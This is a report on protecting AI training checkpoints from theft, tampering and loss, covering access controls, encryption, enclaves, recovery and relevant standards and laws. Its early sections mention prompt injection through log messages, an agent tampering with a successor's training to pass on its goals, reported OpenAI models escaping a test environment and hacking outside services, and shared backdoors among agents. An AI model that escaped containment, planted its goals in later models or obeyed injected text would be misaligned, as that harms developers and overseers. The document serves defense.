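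An agent that monitors a run needs the loss curve, the error messages and the state of the machines, but not the weights. If it finds a problem, it can ask the restart service for a restart, up to an hourly limit. With these permissions, a mistaken agent could waste some computing time but couldn't damage a checkpoint. This matters even if the agent means no harm, since an agent with a 79% success rate fails to finish about one task in five unaided.

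Each agent should have its own identity. If it uses a researcher's account, it gets all of that person's permissions, and no one can tell from the log which of them acted. Researchers also can't watch everything their agents do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents. When an agent starts helpers, they should get no more access than it has, and their credentials should expire when its own do.

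Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders. An outsider can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent reads. For a monitoring agent, that text could be an error message in a log.

Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They thought that models at the time probably couldn't do this but that later ones might soon be able to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Developers should therefore plan for an agent that obtains cluster credentials it wasn't given.

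Approvals from AI agents should not count toward multi-party authorization. Two agents based on the same model could share a backdoor or follow the same hidden instruction, so the second approval would add little protection. Agents can still flag requests that look unusual.

### What developers say they do

In *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that access to storage with sensitive weights required approval from several people, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. It also wrote that an outside consultancy had tested the research environment, but it did not publish the results. OpenAI called the description a snapshot, and its systems have probably changed a good deal since then.

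OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a broader policy with a section on security risks and procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Outsiders can hold the company to such a policy, but it isn't evidence that the controls work. The July escape showed that one test environment failed to contain its models, but it is weak evidence about checkpoint permissions, which are a different control.

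A more direct test would be to give hired attackers an ordinary researcher's account and ask them to export a dummy checkpoint, overwrite an old one and get an altered one signed. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies run similar exercises against AI developers' infrastructure. Until developers publish the results of such tests, outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' own claims about their access controls.

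### Delays and emergency access

Strict controls slow research down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that tighter security in the company's research environments had brought great costs and delays. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after the July incident, and Fortune reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. Those runs stopped because of concern about the models themselves, so access controls alone would disrupt research less than the pause did.

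Banerjee and Aarne think lost productivity keeps companies from adopting many security measures. They also warn that dividing knowledge among teams concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Developers can avoid some delays by approving access for a whole project at once. A researcher could then fine-tune a model inside the cluster for three months without asking again, and would need new approval only to export it.

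Engineers need a separate way to access checkpoints in an emergency. Suppose the cluster fails at night and the service that issues credentials then breaks down, so engineers can't load a checkpoint to restart training. With 16,384 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the developer loses about $33,000 for every hour of waiting. Without an official way in, engineers will be tempted to keep an unofficial one, such as a shared administrator password, which an intruder could use at any time.

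Emergency access should still require two people. If the second person needs 15 minutes to get to a computer, the idle cluster costs about $8,000, a small price for preventing one person or one stolen account from taking over the run. The emergency credential should last about an hour and let the team read the latest checkpoint and restart the job. It shouldn't let them export, overwrite or delete anything, because an attacker might cause the emergency to get this access.

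If the signing service breaks down, the job should still verify the old checkpoint before resuming, since checking a signature requires only the public key. It can set new checkpoints aside unsigned until the service is back. If the counter service is down, the two people can compare the save number with a separate copy of the log.

The system should alert the security team as soon as anyone uses emergency access, and record that person's actions in a log they can't edit. The next working day, reviewers can compare those actions with what the emergency required. The reviewers should replace any credentials used during the emergency and replay part of the training from that period before anyone signs the checkpoints that the job had set aside.

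## How should checkpoints be stored, moved and recovered?

Extra copies of a checkpoint make it easier to recover from a failure, but they also give a thief more places to steal it from. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of loss and a 0.1% chance of theft per year. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them in a year is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

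| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.4% |

Three copies instead of one cut the chance of total loss from 1% to 0.0001%, but triple the chance of theft to 0.3%.

The copies are not independent if one credential opens them all. If one administrator's account can delete all three copies, they still protect against disk failure, but not against an attacker who takes over that account. If there is a 0.05% chance that an attacker does this and deletes the copies, the chance of total loss is about 500 times the figure in the table.

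Copying can also spread mistakes. The mislabeled Pythia-2.8B files in *Lagged Coupling* belonged to the fifth generation of copies, while the oldest version was still intact. A developer should therefore check every copy against the original signed manifest, not against the copy it came from.

### Encryption and key storage

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. A thief needs both a copy and the key, so extra copies add little risk of theft. Developers encrypt checkpoints in storage ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"). Encryption takes little time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for one processor core at about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM, a standard method. If 1,000 machines share a 14 TB checkpoint, each could encrypt its 14 GB share on one core in about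 a second.

AES-GCM also adds a tag that reveals any change to the encrypted file. The tag doesn't replace a signature, because anyone with the key can make a valid tag for an altered file. It doesn't prevent a rollback to an older checkpoint either.

The encryption key should be stored in a separate system from the checkpoint files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an arrangement that is common for models that answer users and would also work for checkpoints. Each model has its own data key, and a key service encrypts that data key with a master key. A machine that needs the weights proves which software it is running, and the service then sends it the data key in a form that only that machine can read.

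An attacker may be able to get around these protections by taking over a cloud administrator's account. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, the attacker finds the encrypted weights, then edits the key service's access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them. The developer can run the key service outside that cloud account, but then has to build it securely and protect its connection to the cluster.

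For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights. That would suit archived checkpoints but not the latest one, which a large run may need every few hours, day or night.

Losing the key means losing every copy. If the key had a 1% chance of loss, three copies of the checkpoint would be hardly safer than one, so the key needs backups too. A key is only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to back up securely than 14 TB of weights.

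### Immutable storage and isolated replicas

Immutable storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. This stops an intruder from deleting files, which encryption can't do. Banerjee and Aarne propose three measures for training data that would also help protect checkpoints: write-once storage, multi-party authorization, and redundant copies that the developer checks by hash.

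Immutable storage preserves a tampered checkpoint as reliably as a good one, so the developer still has to verify each checkpoint before storing it. The protection can also fail if an administrator can lift the lock early, or if an attacker can set the system's clock past the lock's end date. Immutable storage also doesn't prevent anyone from reading the files.

An isolated replica is a copy with its own administrators and credentials, preferably at another site. The backup system should fetch new checkpoints itself, so that the training cluster holds no credentials that an intruder could use to delete the backup. It should only add files, because mirroring every change would also copy deletions and damage. It should also check each new file against its manifest.

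A data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, offers stronger isolation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses diodes in a design for sites that run finished models. A diode leading into a backup site would let checkpoints in and stop a thief from sending them out over the same link. To restore a checkpoint, someone would have to carry disks out of the building. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software make its design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would also be a problem for training, because training code changes often.

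### Retention and deletion

A run that saves 107 checkpoints a day, each 14 TB, would fill 135 petabytes in 90 days. The cleanup program described earlier, which keeps only one checkpoint per day once they are three days old, would cut that to 5.7 petabytes. Deleting old checkpoints also leaves fewer copies to steal, but if the last good state was between two daily checkpoints, the developer loses up to an extra day of work.

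Deleting a file doesn't reliably remove its contents from every disk and backup. If each checkpoint has its own encryption key, the developer can destroy the key instead, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. This fails if someone has copied the key or kept an unencrypted version of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise destroying the unencrypted files left over from training once the encrypted model is ready for use.

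An attacker could make checkpoints in immutable storage permanently unreadable by destroying their encryption key, without touching the files. Destroying a key should therefore require two people and a waiting period during which either of them can cancel it.

| Measure | Against theft | Against tampering | Against loss | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Yes | Reveals changes by anyone without the key | No | Someone obtains or loses the key |
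| Encryption in transit | Yes, on the network | Reveals changes on the way | No | An attacker controls a machine at either end |
| Separate key storage | Yes, if only the file storage is breached | A little | No | An administrator changes the access policy |
| Immutable storage | No | Protects files already saved | Yes, until the lock expires | The saved file was already bad, or someone destroys its key |
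| Isolated replica | No, it is another copy to steal | Preserves an untouched version | Yes | Both sites share an administrator, or the backup copies the damage |
| Longer retention | No, it leaves more copies to steal | Preserves older versions | Yes | The intruder goes unnoticed for even longer |
| Destroying keys | Yes, for old checkpoints | No | No, it can cause loss | An unencrypted copy or a copy of the key survives |

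### Weight enclaves and bandwidth limits

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, is the strictest public proposal for storing and moving weights. It puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network with no connection to the outside world. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen there. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers can't type in and run new code as they go.

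Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The weights are much larger than most of the results that researchers need, so a low enough limit blocks theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number, but if stealing a 0.5 TB model (a trillion weights at 4 bits each) must take at least a year, the limit can be at most about 127 kilobits per second.

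Such a limit would rule out serving the public. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) assumes that a token takes two bytes and that each GPU running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, produces up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At that size, 127 kilobits per second carries about 8,000 tokens per second, less than the output of one such GPU. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research. It suggests removing the model's reasoning text from answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

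The limit applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who gets malicious code approved can still change the weights inside the enclave.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Anything too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted disks. The key is small enough to send separately, and the receiving site can check the files against their manifest. Backups must travel this way too. If a courier takes one checkpoint a day to a second site and a fire destroys the first, the developer loses about a day's training, plus any training done while the last disks were in transit.

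Training one model across two sites would be much harder. In ordinary training, each replica shares its gradients with the others after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that DeepSeek-R1's gradients total about 1.3 TB per step. A model with a trillion weights would produce 2 TB per step, which would take four years to send at 127 kilobits per second.

Some training methods need less communication. With DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites average their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B on two small servers that exchanged data every 500 steps, which cut traffic between them from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. A hundredfold reduction is still far too small to fit under the limit, so the sites would have to exchange disks. If they did this daily, with 20-second steps, they would train for 4,320 steps between averages, almost nine times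 as many as in that test, and it is unclear how well a large model would learn.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make training across sites infeasible, though they mention reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of disks as a speculative possibility. They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough to use instead.

### Protecting weights while a machine uses them

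Confidential computing protects the weights after a machine decrypts them for training. The processor isolates a virtual machine (a computer defined in software) and encrypts its memory so that the host's operating system and administrators can't read or change it. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of what software the virtual machine started with. A key service can check the attestation before releasing the key that decrypts a checkpoint.

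The protected area has to include the GPU, because training happens there. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that data is encrypted as it passes between the processor and the GPU. These GPUs also block the baseboard management controller from accessing the user's data, which removes one way to bypass file permissions.

NVIDIA's confidential computing covers more hardware with each generation of chips, but it still doesn't cover a whole training cluster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the Hopper-generation H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. With the newer B200, NVIDIA can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. Its Vera Rubin systems extend the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs. A run on 16,384 GPUs would still need 228 of those racks, and data would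 have to cross the network between them.

Google's TPUs do not support confidential computing yet, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an undated blog post by elsiejang1. A developer that trains on several kinds of chip can't count on the same protection for all its checkpoints.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the cost of confidential training on one server with eight B200s:

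| Model | Time per step without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The delay came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, not from slower calculations. A 13% delay would add $13 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

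That result is for a single server, and large clusters could perform worse. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this on this hardware. The data must instead go through each server's main processor, over a path that carries about 10 GB per second per GPU, compared with 50 GB per second over the 400-gigabit connection that many training clusters give each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers. They expect TDISP, a newer standard for connecting devices, to allow direct transfers once both GPUs and network cards support it.

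Saving checkpoints should be less of a problem. If 8,000 GPUs split a 14 TB checkpoint evenly, each sends 1.75 GB, which takes about 0.2 seconds at 10 GB per second.

Confidential computing doesn't help if the approved training code is malicious or the checkpoint is already corrupt when the job loads it. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that a compromised host could combine several permitted operations to leak data. They want GPUs that enforce their own isolation, whereas Blackwell GPUs like the B200 rely partly on the main processor for it.

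Someone with physical access to a server may be able to get around the protection too. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue worked out the contents of encrypted memory with the help of a device placed on the memory connection (Intel, 2025). The affected processors include the Xeon 6 series, which Asad and Grunseid used in their server. Intel says its technology is not meant to stop such attacks, and Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks. A developer therefore still needs locks, guards and trustworthy technicians.

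### Recovering from suspected tampering

If a checkpoint fails its hash check, or a model shows signs of a backdoor, the developer should stop the run and block all writes to checkpoint storage. If someone may be copying weights out, the developer should cut the outside connection first.

The next step is to preserve evidence. Engineers should turn off automatic cleanup and cancel any scheduled key deletion, because either could make the last good checkpoint unrecoverable. They should copy the machines' memory before restarting anything, since malicious code may exist only there. They should also copy the suspect checkpoint, the logs and the training code to a place that the affected accounts can't reach.

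Then the team has to find the last checkpoint it can trust, because going back too far throws away good work. After a hardware fault, that could be the latest checkpoint that *SCOUT* verified. But *SCOUT* checks for a replica that differs from the majority, so it would miss malicious code that runs on every replica.

A reliable test for the fault makes the search fast, provided that the fault persists once it appears. Suppose a run has 64 checkpoints, the starting state was clean and the last checkpoint is bad. The team tests the middle one. If it is clean, the fault came later, and if it is bad, the fault is there or earlier. Each test halves the number of possibilities, so six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. If the fault first appeared in checkpoint 41, the search goes like this:

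| Test | Checkpoint | Result | First bad checkpoint is among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Bad | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Bad | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Bad | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Bad | 41 |

The run can resume from checkpoint 40. But if the test misses the fault 10% of the time, the chance of detecting it in all four bad checkpoints is 0.9⁴, or 66%. After a miss, the team would resume from a checkpoint that still has the fault. Testing each checkpoint three times and treating it as bad if any result is positive raises the chance to 99.6%, if the misses are independent and the test gives no false alarms.

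The search also fails if later training has weakened the backdoor, because a bad checkpoint can then pass the test. Without a reliable test, the team may have to replay every interval. With 33 minutes between checkpoints, as in Meta's design, replaying 64 intervals would occupy the full cluster for about 35 hours.

Before resuming training, the developer should first rebuild the affected machines and then replace every credential the intruder could have reached, because an intruder still in the system could steal the new credentials. If the signing key may have leaked, the developer should make a new one, compare the trusted checkpoint's manifest with the separate log, and then sign the manifest again with the new key.

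The resumed run can help investigators find when the tampering first had an effect. If training is deterministic and the team uses the same data, code and settings, the new run should match the old record exactly until that point. The team will probably want to change the code, especially if that was how the intruder got in, so it can compare a short stretch before making changes.

### How far back the developer can go

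A developer can recover from tampering only if at least one earlier checkpoint still exists, so checkpoints must be kept for longer than an intruder goes unnoticed. If someone alters a run on day 60, the developer notices on day 100, and the system keeps checkpoints for 30 days, the oldest checkpoint is from day 70. Every surviving checkpoint is then suspect, and the developer may have to start again. On 16,384 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, repeating 100 days costs about $79 million. With 90 days of retention, the developer could go back to day 59 and repeat 41 days for about $32 million.

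A shorter rollback is also expensive. The estimates below are for repeating ten days of training at the original price and speed. The last column adds three days when the cluster is idle during the investigation.

| GPUs | GPU-hours repeated | Cost of the repeated work | Cost with three idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.9 million | $7.9 million | $10.2 million |
| 32,000 | 7.7 million | $15.4 million | $20 million |
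| 100,000 | 24 million | $48 million | $62 million |

The middle row matches the 32,000 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, according to *SCOUT*. The figures exclude the cost of releasing the model two weeks late.

Even 90 days may be too short. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which a tampered coding model spreads among users and its developer discovers the compromise nine months later. A developer could prepare for this by keeping one checkpoint from each week of the run for as long as anyone uses a model descended from it. A year of weekly checkpoints takes up 728 TB, about half of what the run writes in a day. Routine restarts don't need these checkpoints, so their keys can stay offline.

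## What do security standards and laws require for checkpoints?

Few security standards or laws mention checkpoints, so developers mostly decide for themselves how to protect them. In a February 2026 analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It found that the standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity and access.

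The analysis included four NIST documents: the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the AI Risk Management Framework. It also included ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a type of audit for service companies; and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

The Foundation considers many of the controls in these standards essential, but the standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. They also rely on equipment inspecting traffic as it passes through certain points, and the networks between GPUs have no such points. There are also no common terms for incidents such as checkpoint manipulation. Developers therefore either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data center or invent their own controls, which are hard for outsiders to assess.

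Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where a training cluster needs something different. Developers should treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong integrity and access controls. They should also write response plans for weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, and expect recovery to take a long time.

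### What NIST's existing controls cover

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls that is mandatory for US federal systems and optional for other organizations. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* counts 1,014 controls and enhancements (additions to a control) in 20 families. Many of them have blanks for the organization to fill in. SI-7, for example, requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to whichever software, firmware and information the organization lists, so a developer that leaves checkpoints off its list could comply without hashing them.

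A companion document, SP 800-53B, provides baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. The table matches the needs of checkpoint storage with the closest controls.

| Need | Closest control | In the high-impact baseline? | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only necessary access | AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Who needs the weights, and who may overwrite files |
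| Approval from two people | AC-3(2), dual authorization | No | Which actions require it |
| Detection of altered files | SI-7 and SI-7(1), integrity checks | Yes | Which files to check, and when |
| Protection in storage | SC-28, information at rest | Yes | Which files to protect |
| Prevention of theft over the network | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | No | How to prevent it, and how often to test |
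| Backup and recovery | CP-9 and CP-10 | Yes | How often to back up, and how fast to recover |
| Two people to delete a backup | CP-9(7) | No | Which backups it covers |
| Protection against rollback | None specific | – | Everything, including the save counter |
| Proof that training ran correctly | None specific | – | Everything, including replay |

The Foundation's claim is correct, but the gap is smaller than it may sound. A good security team could build most of the protection a checkpoint needs from existing controls. Those controls don't include a rule applying them to checkpoints, a defense against rollback, or a way to check the training itself. The high-impact baseline, which the Foundation suggests as a starting point, also leaves out two-person approval and the control against exfiltration.

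How a developer classifies a checkpoint also affects its protection. If it counts as a backup, CP-9 requires the developer to protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability. SI-7 requires integrity checks on a checkpoint that counts as ordinary working data only if the developer has listed it for checking.

Another control, SI-7(15), requires cryptographic authentication of software and firmware before installation. A developer could reasonably classify a pickle checkpoint as software, because it can contain commands. SI-7(15) would not obviously apply to a safetensors file, even though an attacker can tamper with that too.

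### NIST's draft and its unfinished overlays

NIST published SP 800-239, its draft analysis of AI data center security, in July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson find "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" for these data centers. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work.

Guo and Tomlinson discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from hardware failures. They recommend "intelligent checkpointing and recovery", along with spare hardware and active monitoring. They also describe a method in which the machines that are still working repeat only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed, so the job doesn't have to go back to a checkpoint. Loading checkpoints less often would also give an attacker fewer chances to get a tampered one loaded.

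In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson come closest to a security requirement for checkpoints when they say they want mechanisms that bypass faulty hardware "without compromising the security or integrity of the workload", but they don't specify hashes, signatures or protection against rollback. They also say it is important to categorize the security needs of "raw data, intermediate data, and AI models", but a half-trained checkpoint could be either intermediate data or a model. More usefully for investigators, they suggest using the history of access to models and their versions to trace where a model came from and spot anomalies.

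On August 24, 2026, the publication page for Guo and Tomlinson's analysis listed only the draft, with comments due by September 25. Finalizing it before the end of the year would be quick. Even the final version would not add requirements, because it would be an analysis on which NIST plans to base later guidelines.

NIST is also working on overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system. It originally planned to publish the first one for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In early December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only a concept paper and an outline of one overlay. The project's name changed in October because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

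The outline is for predictive AI, which has little to do with training a frontier language model. The overlay for AI developers would be more relevant. NIST plans for it to connect the SP 800-53 controls to a list of security-critical model artifacts from an earlier NIST publication, so developers could finally see which controls apply to weights.

In the predictive AI outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organization already has the moderate-impact baseline, which is weaker than the one the Foundation recommends. For example, the moderate baseline leaves out SI-7(15). NIST asked for comments on this assumption, so it may change. The overlays will be optional.

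### Security Level 5

The SL5 draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, each of which corresponds to a level of attacker. According to Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 should stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the use of a state's existing infrastructure.

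Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. As updated in June 2026, it contains 43 controls in 10 families. They chose measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, new security features in AI chips, and staff vetting. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Most ordinary controls would still apply, and later versions will list them.

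The draft includes the two controls missing from the high-impact baseline, two-person approval and prevention of exfiltration, and adds weight enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data. It is less specific about tampering with stored files. Integrity is one of its three objectives, but its integrity controls cover incoming data, chip firmware and the code that runs on the chips, and none requires developers to sign or hash saved checkpoints. The draft's 10 control families also omit contingency planning, the SP 800-53 family that covers backups and recovery.

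The draft's controls apply to models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. A half-trained model may not pass them yet, so developers should apply the controls from the start of any run they expect to produce a covered model.

The main argument for requiring so much is that a laboratory can't put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in a few months. If it waits until states are trying to steal or sabotage its models, it will be years too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before laboratories reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to prepare for SL5 that would address malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

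In a later report on government's role, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and make the United States less competitive. But it also questions whether self-regulation is enough when companies are competing. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge problems with their proposal. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and it's unclear how much assurance a developer provides by certifying its own buildings.

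RAND objects mainly to compulsory rules, and the SL5 draft is voluntary. The timing argument is strong for buildings and chips, but not for most defenses against checkpoint tampering. A developer can set up signed manifests, a save counter and separate backups in months on existing hardware, so it has no reason to wait for SL5.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mentions tampering. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main security duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

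These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't prescribe any particular measure, such as hashing, two-person approval or backups.

Whether intermediate checkpoints count as frontier models depends on how one reads the law's definitions. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this would not cover checkpoints from a 90-day run that uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate until day 23. But the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count while it is still in training. The second reading makes more sense because tampering on day 10 also matters.

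The law probably doesn't cover the optimizer state. It defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine the model's outputs, and Adam's averages have no direct effect on outputs. The word "unreleased" is also unclear, because the public can use a model through the developer's website while its weights remain secret.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". So a developer that discovers a stolen or backdoored checkpoint before anyone gets hurt doesn't have to report it under this part of the definition. This is a serious weakness because other developers could learn the most from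 a warning at that stage.

California does not inspect developers' security or require an independent audit of it. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes false statements about it or fails to report an incident. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Since developers can be fined for breaking specific promises, they have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. They may remove details from the published version to protect their security, but must keep the full text for five years.

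Much of the enforcement may depend on employees. The law protects staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. It could protect a security engineer who reports that the company isn't checking its checkpoints in the way its framework promises.

New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in October 2025 (MultiState, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

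### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by using other methods.

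Signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, including development before release. They must keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. This commitment doesn't mention modification, though an outsider usually has to gain unauthorized access before tampering with a checkpoint. The wording fits less well when an employee with permission to write checkpoints alters one, but signatories must also plan for insider threats.

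The code covers intermediate checkpoints more clearly than SB 53 in one respect, because its security commitment lasts until the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. It should therefore also cover archived checkpoints. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes more specific measures, including a register of where parameters are stored, limits on copying, and protection in storage and in transit. A register would be especially useful for a training run that saves hundreds of checkpoints.

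Two other provisions could weaken protection early in training. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, and companies can strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable. Both provisions make sense for theft, since few people would steal a model worse than a free one, but they make less sense for tampering, because a backdoor planted in a weak early checkpoint may still be there when the model is much more capable.

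Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report covers which attackers the company aims to stop, what security measures it uses, and how those measures compare with guidance such as RAND's. It must also include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office normally gets the company's own report without redactions, so it can see more than readers of a framework published in California. But the report comes after most of the training, when it may be too late to prevent tampering.

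The Commission's enforcement powers, including requesting information and recalling models, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

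### Comparing the documents

| Document | Theft | Tampering | Recovery | Legal force | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | General controls, with exfiltration prevention optional | Integrity checks, if the developer lists checkpoints | Backup and recovery controls | Binding for US federal systems, voluntary for others | Depends on the program that applies it |
| NIST SP 800-239 (draft) | Names it as a threat | Names it as a threat, without specific checkpoint controls | Checkpoints as protection against failures | None | None |
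| SL5 draft | Two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data | Controls on code, firmware and incoming data, but no checkpoint signing | Left to other standards | None | The developer certifies its own facilities |
| California SB 53 | The developer must describe and follow its own practices | Same as for theft | No specific requirement for checkpoints | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports to the state, but no required security audit |
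| EU code of practice | Explicitly covered | Covered indirectly, as unauthorized access | Not part of the main security commitment | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | The AI Office receives a report, with any available independent reviews |
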